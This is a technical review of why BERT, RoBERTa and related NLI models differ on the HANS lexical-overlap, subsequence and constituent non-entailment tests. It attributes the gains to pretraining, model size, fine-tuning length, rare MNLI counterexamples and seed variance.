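# Why fine-tuned language models improved on HANS non-entailment examples: pretraining, model size and counterexamples in the training data

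## The HANS test and the possible causes of rising accuracy

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check for one family of shortcuts. The broadest shortcut, the lexical-overlap heuristic, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

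BERT-base, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, fails most of the HANS pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. RoBERTa-large, which Facebook researchers published in 2019, gets most of them right. On ordinary NLI test data, the two models differ in accuracy by only a few percentage points. RoBERTa-large is about three times the size of BERT-base and was trained on ten times as much text, so this comparison alone can't establish what caused the improvement.

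Nearly all the models learned NLI from the same dataset, MultiNLI (or MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including travel guides, government reports and telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three sentences: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The dataset has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, and for MNLI it usually means accuracy on the development set.

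One development pair, labeled entailment, has the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11". The worker changed one verb and dropped the time. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* does not discuss why workers might write this way, but *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) offers the guess that reusing the premise's words is the easiest way to write a sentence that has to be true.

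### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages, and the later models follow the same pattern. The first stage, pretraining, uses unlabelled text. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the originals from the words on both sides. In a second pretraining task, the model predicts whether one stretch of text followed another in the source document, as it did in half the pairs. BERT went through 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia about 40 times.

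Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on labelled examples. For NLI, the model receives the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence with a special marker at the front. The model's final vector for that marker feeds a small new output layer, which scores the three labels. In BERT-base this layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, while the whole model has 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, but the original recipe makes only three passes (epochs) over the labelled data. A fine-tuned model's information about English grammar therefore comes mostly from pretraining, but it has to learn from MNLI how that grammar relates to the three labels.

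### How HANS works

HANS targets three heuristics. The lexical-overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis made from its words. It fails on *The doctor was paid by the actor*, which does not entail *The doctor paid the actor*. The subsequence heuristic applies only to hypotheses that are unbroken runs of words from the premise. It fails on *The doctor near the actor danced*, which does not entail *The actor danced*. The constituent heuristic applies only to hypotheses that are complete grammatical units of the premise, such as a clause. It fails on *If the artist slept, the actor ran*, which does not entail *The artist slept*. The three are nested because every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic will therefore get all three kinds of failing example wrong.

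For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates, five in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A template is a pair of sentence patterns with slots, such as "The N1 V the N2" and "The N2 V the N1", which yields pairs like *The senators mentioned the artist* and *The artist mentioned the senators*. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 overall, half entailment and half non-entailment.

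Several controls in HANS affect how its scores can be interpreted. The pairs for a broader heuristic exclude any that fit a narrower one, so the three sets do not overlap. Any noun in the core vocabulary could plausibly be the subject or object of any of the verbs, which rules out sentences like "the book read the student" that a model could reject on plausibility alone. When a pair depends on the grammar of a specific verb, that verb appears at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training set, so unfamiliarity with the verb is unlikely to explain a failure.

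MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), while HANS has only entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because the choice between them is sometimes unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, so the strict label is neutral, but an annotator might well choose contradiction. To score a model, they take its highest-scoring label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the scores for those two labels first made little difference, because the models nearly always gave a single label more than half the probability.

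Collapsing neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" also changes the accuracy expected by chance. A model that picks among the three labels at random will answer "non-entailment" two times in three, so it gets about 67% of the non-entailment half and 33% of the entailment half right. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) gives this bias as a reason to report the average over the two halves, where random guessing still scores 50%.

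HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers found some of the sentences confusing without favouring either answer. They got 75% of entailment pairs and 77% of non-entailment pairs right, whereas a model that followed the heuristics would answer "entailment" every time.

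### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) has no access to word order, ESIM processes the words of each sentence in sequence, and SPINN combines words along a parse tree. The fourth, BERT-base, was a much stronger NLI model than the other three. The columns on the right give accuracy on the non-entailment pairs only.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
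|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT-base | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the entailment pairs, where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored 93% or more in each category. This is close to the 100% a model would score on these pairs by answering "entailment" every time.

BERT's 16% averages very uneven results. On the lexical-overlap pairs, it got 39% of the conjunction cases right (*The actor and the doctor saw the artist* does not entail *The actor saw the doctor*), 25% of those with prepositional phrases, 18% of those with relative clauses, and 0% of the subject-object swaps and passives. In the constituent set, it was right about half the time when the hypothesis was a clause under a word like *if* or *unless*, and 0% of the time when it was the clause outside the conditional. A later model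 could therefore raise its average considerably by mastering a few constructions while still failing completely on others.

Papers report HANS scores in different ways, and the conversion is simple because the two halves are the same size. For BERT-base in 2019:

overall accuracy = (entailment + non-entailment) / 2 = (97.3% + 12.0%) / 2 ≈ 54.7%

An overall score in the fifties therefore means that a model gets nearly all the non-entailment pairs wrong. If accuracy on entailment pairs stays close to 100%, non-entailment accuracy is roughly twice the overall score minus 100. An overall score of 75% then corresponds to about 50% on non-entailment pairs, and each one-point gain overall corresponds to a two-point gain on those pairs. This estimate is a lower bound, because a model that misses some entailment pairs must get more non-entailment pairs right to reach the same overall score.

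Some papers narrow the measure further, to the lexical-overlap pairs in the non-entailment half. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports three figures for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base: 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs. The 2019 finding for this model still holds. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses HANS as a diagnostic for newer models, LLaMA and Qwen, and again most of the proposed method's gain is on the non-entailment pairs.

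A low HANS score may be less serious in practice than it looks. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares HANS with non-entailment pairs from the MNLI development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Pretrained models fine-tuned on MNLI scored 56.2% on the HANS non-entailment pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI ones. HANS uses many passives and adverbs like *probably*, which are rare in MNLI, so a wrong answer may reflect an unfamiliar construction as much as a reliance on word overlap. Likewise, a model's score may rise because it has stopped relying on word overlap or because it handles passives better.

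### What the MNLI training data contain

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that fit each heuristic's condition and sorted them by whether the label agreed with the heuristic.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The rows are nested, as the heuristics are, so the 261 pairs include the 72, which include the 58. A model that applied the lexical-overlap heuristic to these 2,419 pairs would get 89% of them right, a higher accuracy than BERT-base achieves on MNLI as a whole.

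The contradicting pairs, or counterexamples, make up only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 1,500. If the development set has them in the same proportion, its 20,000 pairs contain about 13, and a model that failed every one would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The ordinary MNLI score therefore hardly distinguishes a model that follows the heuristic from one that does not.

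Even 261 may overstate the evidence against the overlap shortcut. In 133 of these pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in *I don't care* and *I care*. A model could get all of these right by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, while still using the overlap shortcut for everything else. Negation does not explain the other 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 training examples. Some of them reverse the word order, such as *A subcategory of accuracy is consistency* paired with *Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency*. The count depends on how strictly one defines overlap, and the deletion experiment described later uses 727 counterexamples.

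McCoy and colleagues thought the models failed mostly because of the training data. They cite work by Yoav Goldberg in which the same BERT-base did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires at least some distinction between a subject and an object. Yet on HANS it got none of the subject-object swaps right. They think BERT had the grammatical information, but training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information. However, SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same MNLI pairs, so the dataset must contain some usable signal, and how much of it a model picks up depends on the model.

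### How the model families differ

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and changed the pretraining. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed the architecture as well. T5 is another family of pretrained models, and *DeBERTa* gives the size of the largest T5 model.

| Family | Parameters | Pretraining text | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million (base), 340 million (large) | 16GB of books and Wikipedia | Predict masked words; judge whether one passage follows another |
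| RoBERTa | about 125 million (base), 355 million (large) | 160GB: the same, plus news, web pages and stories | Predict masked words |
| DeBERTa | 1.5 billion (largest); base and large match BERT in layers and width | 78GB (base and large), 160GB (largest) | Predict masked words |
| T5 | 11 billion (largest) | – | – |

RoBERTa has more parameters than BERT at the same size mainly because its vocabulary is bigger. The difference in their training is much greater than the difference in the amount of text. BERT was trained on 256 sequences per step for a million steps, and RoBERTa on about 8,000 per step for 500,000 steps, or about sixteen times as many sequences in total.

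Liu and colleagues also made these changes to their large model one at a time, which shows where the gain on ordinary MNLI came from. BERT-large scored 86.6%. RoBERTa scored 89.0% with roughly BERT's text and 100,000 steps, and 89.3% when the text was increased to 160GB. Longer pretraining on that larger set raised accuracy to 90.0% at 300,000 steps and 90.2% at 500,000. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came before any text was added, although even the shortest of these runs processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's pretraining. "More pretraining" can mean more varied text or more passes over the same text, and these may have different effects. Liu and colleagues did not evaluate on HANS, so their results don't directly show how these changes affected non-entailment accuracy.

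DeBERTa also differs in architecture. It represents each word by two vectors, one for content and one for position, and uses both to compute the attention between words. Because the lexical-overlap heuristic ignores word order, an architecture that handles position differently might do better on HANS for that reason alone. DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ in both architecture and the amount of pretraining text, so comparing them doesn't isolate either factor. Comparing T5 with RoBERTa-large also involves a roughly thirtyfold difference in size.

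### Four candidate causes

McCoy and colleagues suggested the first possible cause, the amount of pretraining, in their 2019 discussion. BERT was the only one of their four models trained on a large body of text before MNLI, so they could not rule out that its lead came from the quantity of data rather than its architecture. If the amount of pretraining matters, two models with the same size, design and fine-tuning should differ on the non-entailment pairs when one has had more pretraining. The cleanest test is to compare otherwise identical models pretrained on increasing amounts of text.

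If model size caused the improvement, the large version of a model should do better on HANS than the base version, even when both have the same pretraining text and tasks. BERT-base and BERT-large are a good pair for testing this because Devlin and colleagues pretrained both on the same text for the same number of steps. If BERT-large still fails on HANS, size alone, at least within that range, cannot explain RoBERTa-large's higher accuracy.

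The length of fine-tuning may also affect accuracy on HANS, though papers often treat it as a technical detail. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for up to ten, stopping early according to accuracy on the development set. RoBERTa could therefore train on each counterexample up to ten times, compared with three for BERT. The later passes may matter more for rare examples, because once a model fits the easy majority of pairs, those pairs contribute little to the training loss and the examples it still gets wrong account for a growing share of the updates. If so, a single pretrained model should keep improving on HANS as fine-tuning continues, even after its MNLI accuracy has levelled off.

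The last possible cause is the counterexamples in the training data. If a model learns from them that word overlap is not enough for entailment, then deleting them from MNLI should lower its non-entailment accuracy by more than deleting the same number of random pairs. Adding more should raise it, and McCoy and colleagues had early evidence of this from training on HANS-like pairs. If deletion changes nothing, the model must have learned to answer correctly from pretraining or from ordinary MNLI pairs with less overlap.

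BERT and RoBERTa are both fine-tuned on the same MNLI data, with the same 261 counterexamples, so the counterexamples alone cannot explain why the two models differ. They can account for the gap only in combination with one of the other causes, for instance if more pretraining lets a model learn more from each counterexample. In that case, the improvement cannot be cleanly divided between pretraining and the counterexamples, since removing either one would remove much of the effect.

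Chance also affects accuracy on HANS. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports on 100 fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained BERT. All scored near 84% on MNLI but generalized very differently. *UNMASK* reports 9.5% accuracy for BERT-base on the lexical-overlap pairs, with a spread of plus or minus 9.8 points. With that much variation, a ten-point difference between two runs of BERT-base is weak evidence for any of the four causes.

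## BERT and RoBERTa compared at two sizes

BERT and RoBERTa each come in a base and a large size, and at each size the two models have the same number of layers and the same width. Comparing base with large shows the effect of size under one kind of pretraining. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa at one size shows the combined effect of all the changes Facebook's researchers made to pretraining.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned all four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. In each run, they trained for 20 epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the best accuracy on the MNLI development set. The table gives overall HANS accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

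| | Base | Large | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.5 (3.4) | 71.4 (0.6) | 8.9 |
| RoBERTa | 74.1 (0.9) | 77.1 (1.6) | 3.0 |
| Gain from RoBERTa's pretraining | 11.6 | 5.7 | |

The same models scored between 84.5% and 89.1% on MNLI, a spread of 4.6 points. On HANS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large are 14.6 points apart overall. If the models get nearly all the entailment pairs right, their accuracies on the non-entailment pairs are about 25% for BERT-base, 43% for BERT-large, 48% for RoBERTa-base and 54% for RoBERTa-large, a spread of about 29 points.

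*Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports a RoBERTa model's accuracy on both halves of HANS, which can be used to check this conversion. The model scored 77.6% overall, 99.7% on the entailment pairs and 55.5% on the non-entailment pairs. A model with this overall score still gets almost half of the non-entailment pairs wrong.

Tu and colleagues also trained a fifth model, with BERT-base's architecture but random starting weights and no pretraining. It reached 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS. The overall HANS score alone can't show whether this model answered "entailment" every time or guessed at random. In earlier results that Tu and colleagues quote, ESIM, another model without this kind of pretraining, scored about ten points higher on MNLI (78.1%) but no higher on HANS (49.1%). In BERT-base's architecture, pretraining on BERT's 16GB of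 text raised HANS accuracy by 12.6 points, from 49.9% to 62.5%, about as much as changing from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base did.

### The same grid with other training code

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned the same four models in two ways. They ran each model three times with the standard trainer from Hugging Face's Transformers library. With their own code, they ran BERT-base 16 times, RoBERTa-base ten times and each large model three times.

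| | Tu and colleagues | Hugging Face trainer | Custom trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 53.98 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 71.4 | 72.04 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 73.11 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 79.95 | 82.05 |
| BERT to RoBERTa, base size | +11.6 | +19.13 | +8.7 |
| BERT to RoBERTa, large size | +5.7 | +7.91 | +4.25 |
| Base to large, BERT | +8.9 | +18.06 | +8.8 |
| Base to large, RoBERTa | +3.0 | +6.84 | +4.35 |
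| Both changes together | +14.6 | +25.97 | +13.05 |

The scores differ considerably between the three columns, but the pattern is the same. RoBERTa's pretraining adds less than half as much to a large model as to a base model, and the larger size adds less than half as much to RoBERTa as to BERT. In Tu and colleagues' results, the gains of RoBERTa-base and BERT-large over BERT-base sum to 20.5 points, but RoBERTa-large gains only 14.6. That difference of 5.9 points compares with 11.2 for the Hugging Face trainer and about 4.5 for the custom one.

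Variation between fine-tuning runs probably doesn't explain these shortfalls. If the runs are independent, their standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.7 points on the 5.9-point shortfall, 1.4 on the 11.2 and 1.9 on the 4.5. The 4.5-point shortfall, from the custom trainer, is the weakest result of the three, at a little over two standard errors.

### Why the gain has no fixed shares

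The share of the 14.6-point improvement from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large that came from pretraining depends on whether pretraining or size is changed first. Changing pretraining first gains 11.6 points and then increasing the size gains 3.0, so pretraining accounts for 79% of the improvement. Changing the size first gains 8.9 points and leaves 5.7 for pretraining, or 39%. Neither order is better supported by the data.

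If the gains added up, the order wouldn't matter. Instead the total contains a third term:

14.6 = 11.6 (pretraining) + 8.9 (size) − 5.9 (overlap between them)

The overlap belongs to neither cause alone. Splitting it equally, which amounts to averaging the two routes, would attribute 59% of the improvement to pretraining in the results of Tu and colleagues, 52% with the Hugging Face trainer and 50% with the custom one. But the equal split is only a convention, and pretraining's share also changes with the training setup.

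### Ceilings and shared routes

The 100% limit on accuracy, the simplest ceiling that could make the gains shrink in this way, probably isn't the cause. The models get only about half of the non-entailment pairs right, and the gains also shrink when measured in odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which have no upper limit. Based on the estimated non-entailment accuracies, RoBERTa's pretraining multiplies BERT-base's odds by 2.8 and BERT-large's by only 1.6.

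A lower ceiling, set by what models can learn from MNLI, is more plausible. Tu and colleagues split the base models' overall scores by heuristic. The RoBERTa model from *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* can be compared with these models, though its training differed.

| | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
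| RoBERTa-base | 88.5 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa, other study | 95.6 | 69.2 | 68.1 |

RoBERTa has little room to improve on the lexical-overlap pairs. It has plenty of room on the other two sets, yet the two RoBERTa models differ there by only a few points. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data has few examples of the other constructions, since 85% of the HANS-like counterexamples they found in MNLI are of the lexical-overlap kind. The models can represent the distinctions, since all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS when fine-tuned directly on HANS pairs.

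RoBERTa-large reached 82% with the custom trainer, so 77% can't be the limit for a model fine-tuned on MNLI. Any limit must depend on the fine-tuning method as well as the data.

The other explanation is that size and pretraining both help by teaching the model more grammar. A large model may learn more grammar from 16GB of text than a small one does, and a small model may learn the same grammar if it gets more text and more training steps. Whichever change is made first would then produce most of the gain. The scores of BERT-large and RoBERTa-base fit this explanation well. BERT-large has nearly three times as many parameters and RoBERTa-base was pretrained on ten times as much text, yet their HANS scores differ by at most 2.7 points in any column, and by at most 0.1 with the custom trainer.

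BERT-large and RoBERTa-base could have different abilities despite their similar average scores. If the shared-route explanation is right, they should mostly succeed on the same HANS templates, which could be tested by comparing their scores on each template. Both explanations could be true, and comparing only two levels of each cause can't separate them. Separating them requires testing several levels of one cause while holding the other fixed, as in the experiments with controlled amounts of pretraining text.

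### Smaller BERTs and ALBERT

A longer series of models exists for comparing sizes. In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) pretrained 24 small versions of BERT on the same books and Wikipedia text, with the same two tasks. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned four of these, BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, along with two sizes of ALBERT, a model that Google researchers designed to need fewer parameters. The MNLI column is from the Hugging Face trainer.

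| Model | Layers × width | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, Hugging Face | HANS, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 × 128 | 4.4M | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 4 × 256 | 11.3M | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 4 × 512 | 29.1M | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 8 × 512 | 41.7M | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 12 × 768 | 110M | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 × 768 | 11M | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
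| ALBERT-large | 24 × 1024 | 17M | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the parameter count rises more than ninefold and MNLI accuracy by 15 points, while HANS accuracy changes by one or two points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports HANS accuracy separately on entailment and non-entailment pairs for TinyBERT, a very small BERT. TinyBERT shows the usual pattern behind a score near 50%, with at least 99.4% accuracy on every kind of entailment pair but 0% on the subsequence non-entailment pairs and 1.3% on the constituent ones.

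Across these four models, size has no apparent effect on HANS performance. The next larger model scores 17 points higher with the custom trainer, and BERT-large gains a further 9. Bhargava and colleagues describe this as a threshold, below which extra size doesn't help. Because depth and width both increase across the series, these results don't show whether the threshold depends on depth, width or both.

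At the bottom of the size range, size and pretraining helped only in combination. BERT-medium, which was pretrained, scored about 51%, and the larger BERT-base scored 49.9% without pretraining. Only BERT-base with pretraining rose clearly above 50%, and it did so in two of the three setups. At the top of the range, size and pretraining each make the other less necessary. Both patterns would appear if size and pretraining each moved a model along an S-shaped curve that starts flat, steepens around BERT-base and flattens again near RoBERTa-large. This is a guess from a handful of models, but it fits them better than a fixed number of points per doubling of size would.

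HANS accuracy does not track parameter count when ALBERT is included in the comparison. ALBERT-base has almost the same number of parameters as BERT-mini but scores 16 or 17 points higher. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of parameters in two ways, and a comparison with BERT-base, which has 108 million parameters by their count, illustrates how much each one saves.

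BERT-base stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of about 30,000 word pieces, which takes 23 million parameters. ALBERT stores only 128 numbers per word piece and uses one extra matrix to expand them to 768:

30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768 ≈ 3.9 million

The other 85 million of BERT-base's parameters are mostly in its 12 layers, at about 7 million each. ALBERT applies one set of layer weights 12 times, so its total is about 3.9 + 7.1 = 11 million. According to *ALBERT Large v2*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the larger model, the computation stays similar to that of a BERT with the same number of layers, because the model still runs through every layer.

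A parameter count thus measures storage and can be a poor guide to how much processing a sentence gets. The counts for the small BERTs, by contrast, overstate the processing. In BERT-tiny, the word-piece vectors take up 30,000 × 128 = 3.8 million of the 4.4 million parameters, which leaves very little for combining the words. In BERT-small, they take up about half. Layers and width sort the seven models in the table better than parameters do, since those that rise well above 50% have at least 12 layers and a width of at least 768.

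Bhargava and colleagues take ALBERT's results as a sign that sharing parameters between layers is effective, but ALBERT-base's good HANS score may owe as much to its pretraining as to its design. They tested ALBERT's second version. According to Synced (2020), Google trained this version with additional data and without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), for ten million steps at base size and three million at the other sizes. BERT was trained for one million steps. Lan and colleagues used 4,096 sequences per step for the original ALBERT, compared with 256 for BERT. If the second version kept that number, ALBERT-base processed 160 times as many sequences as BERT-base.

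The 2022 survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* gives the usual explanation of such results, which is that smaller models have less capacity and so depend more on superficial patterns in the data. This explanation fits the differences between base and large models within each family, but not across families, where RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large and ALBERT-base matches or beats a BERT-base ten times its size. The survey also notes that models of similar size can differ in robustness when their pretraining tasks differ.

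### What changes between BERT and RoBERTa

Tu and colleagues included RoBERTa to study the effect of more pretraining text, and they list "more pre-training data" among the factors that improve accuracy on HANS. Their comparison can't show that the extra text caused the improvement, because RoBERTa differs from BERT in much more than the amount of text. Liu and colleagues tested several of the changes separately, and the last column gives the effect of each on MNLI accuracy.

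| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16GB of books and Wikipedia | 160GB, adding news, web pages and stories | 89.0 → 89.3 (large) |
| Steps on the larger text | – | 100,000, raised to 500,000 | 89.3 → 90.2 (large) |
| Sequences per step, equal passes over the text | 256 | About 8,000 | 84.7 → 84.6 (base) |
| Masking | Ten fixed patterns per sequence | A new pattern each time | 84.3 → 84.0 (base) |
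| Next-sentence task | Yes | No, with text packed as full sentences | 84.0 → 84.7 (base) |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 word pieces | 50,000 pieces built from bytes | Slightly worse on some tasks |
| Sequence length | Short for the first 90% of steps | Full length throughout | – |

RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT, and on more varied text. The added material includes 76GB of news articles and 38GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. The models in Tu and colleagues' comparison also differ in how they handle capital letters, which the BERT they used ignores and their RoBERTa does not.

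None of the changes tested at base size moved MNLI accuracy by more than 0.7 points, but they could still matter more for HANS.

BERT's next-sentence task, for example, took its non-consecutive passages from different documents. Lan and colleagues argue that a model can therefore mostly solve the task by checking whether the passages share a topic. That check presumably relies on related or repeated words, which is close to the shortcut that HANS tests. In ALBERT, they replaced the task with one in which the passages are always consecutive and the model has to tell whether their order was swapped. A model trained on BERT's task did no better than chance on this one.

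*Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* (2019) gives direct evidence that the choice of sentence-pair task in pretraining can affect HANS scores. A BERT-base with a modified sentence-pair task improved by 160% in relative terms on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs, and by 20% on subject-object swaps such as *The doctor saw the lawyer* and *The lawyer saw the doctor*. So dropping the next-sentence task may be part of why RoBERTa does better. But dropping it can't be essential, because BERT-large was pretrained with that task and still scored above 70%.

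The comparison by size is less confounded, at least for BERT, because its two sizes had the same pretraining. But Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the base models with 32 examples per step and the large ones with 16, so the large models received twice as many updates in each epoch. These extra updates may account for some of the 8.9 points.

Each cell of the grid also depends on a single pretraining run, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that HANS accuracy varies with the random seed used in pretraining as well as the one used in fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it, and they released 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT-base so that others could test the procedure. Bhargava and colleagues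 make a similar distinction about RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-large in consistency, which may mean that RoBERTa is inherently better or only that this instance of RoBERTa happens to be better than this instance of BERT. More fine-tuning runs can't show which explanation is right, because they all start from the same released weights.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) uses a stricter design. For each of five BERT sizes, from mini to large, it uses ten pretraining runs with the same recipe and five fine-tuning runs from each, which gives 50 models per size and task. HANS scores for such a set would separate the effect of size from chance variation between pretraining runs. A matching set for RoBERTa would take far more compute.

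### The same model with different training code

BERT-base scored 53.98% on HANS with the Hugging Face trainer and 69% with the custom one, while its MNLI scores were nearly the same, at 83.74% and 84%. The 15-point difference on HANS is larger than the gain from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base that Tu and colleagues reported, and larger than the gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large with the custom trainer.

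Bhargava and colleagues rule out the architecture as the cause, and they used the same type of optimizer with similar learning rates in both setups. They report four epochs for the custom runs but don't say whether both setups used the same number of epochs and the same batch size. They suggest that batch size may explain why the custom runs varied more. "Training code" may therefore include ordinary settings that they could have matched. One of these, the length of fine-tuning, has a large effect on BERT-base.

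The other models were much less sensitive to the choice of trainer. Changing from the Hugging Face trainer to the custom one added 5.8 points for BERT-large, 4.6 for RoBERTa-base and 2.1 for RoBERTa-large. The models from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium gained at most 1.3 points, and ALBERT-large didn't gain. BERT-base seems to be at a point where small differences in training decide whether a model starts to get non-entailment pairs right, as would be expected on the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

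MNLI accuracy barely helps predict a model's accuracy on HANS. Training loss probably doesn't help either, since *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports that fine-tuned models with the same training loss can differ noticeably on test data. The 100 runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* all used the same code and trained for three epochs, so differences between setups add to the variation found among those runs.

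Published HANS scores for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5% before the custom trainer's 69%, according to Bhargava and colleagues. Comparing models from different papers can therefore be badly misleading. The gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large is 28 points if BERT-base comes from the Hugging Face trainer and RoBERTa-large from the custom one, but 11 points if the trainers are swapped.

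## One hundred copies of BERT that differ only in random seed

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen measured how much a HANS score depends on chance by fine-tuning the same released, pretrained BERT-base model on MNLI 100 times. Each run used the same training pairs for three epochs. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training pairs.

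The 100 models behaved similarly on MNLI, scoring between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. One of those 526 is a counterexample to the overlap heuristic. In its premise, a character leaves one animal, Whitebelly, and borrows another, Gray Cloud. The hypothesis swaps the two names.

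On the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs of HANS, the same models scored anywhere from 5% to 55%.

### Which constructions vary most

The table gives accuracy on non-entailment pairs, in percent, across the 100 runs.

| Pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject-object swap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
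| – relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The size of the test set can't explain this spread. With 5,000 lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs, random sampling of pairs would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with the observed 12. All the models were also tested on the same pairs.

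The variation is most striking on the subject-object swaps, where a model only has to tell subject from object. Some runs got none of these examples right, while others got two-thirds right. In the original HANS paper, BERT-base scored 16% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs. That is one standard deviation below the mean of the 100 runs, so the first published result for BERT was probably somewhat unlucky.

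Most of this variation between copies is hard to see in overall HANS accuracy, because the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs are a sixth of the test set. A 50-point difference in accuracy on those pairs changes the overall score by only about eight points.

### What the spread means for the four causes

The 100 models had the same pretraining, size, length of fine-tuning and counterexamples, but their results on lexical-overlap pairs differed. For BERT-base, then, these four factors together determine only a range of possible outcomes. A claim that one of them caused an improvement has to mean that it shifted the whole range, which can't be shown by testing a single fine-tuned model.

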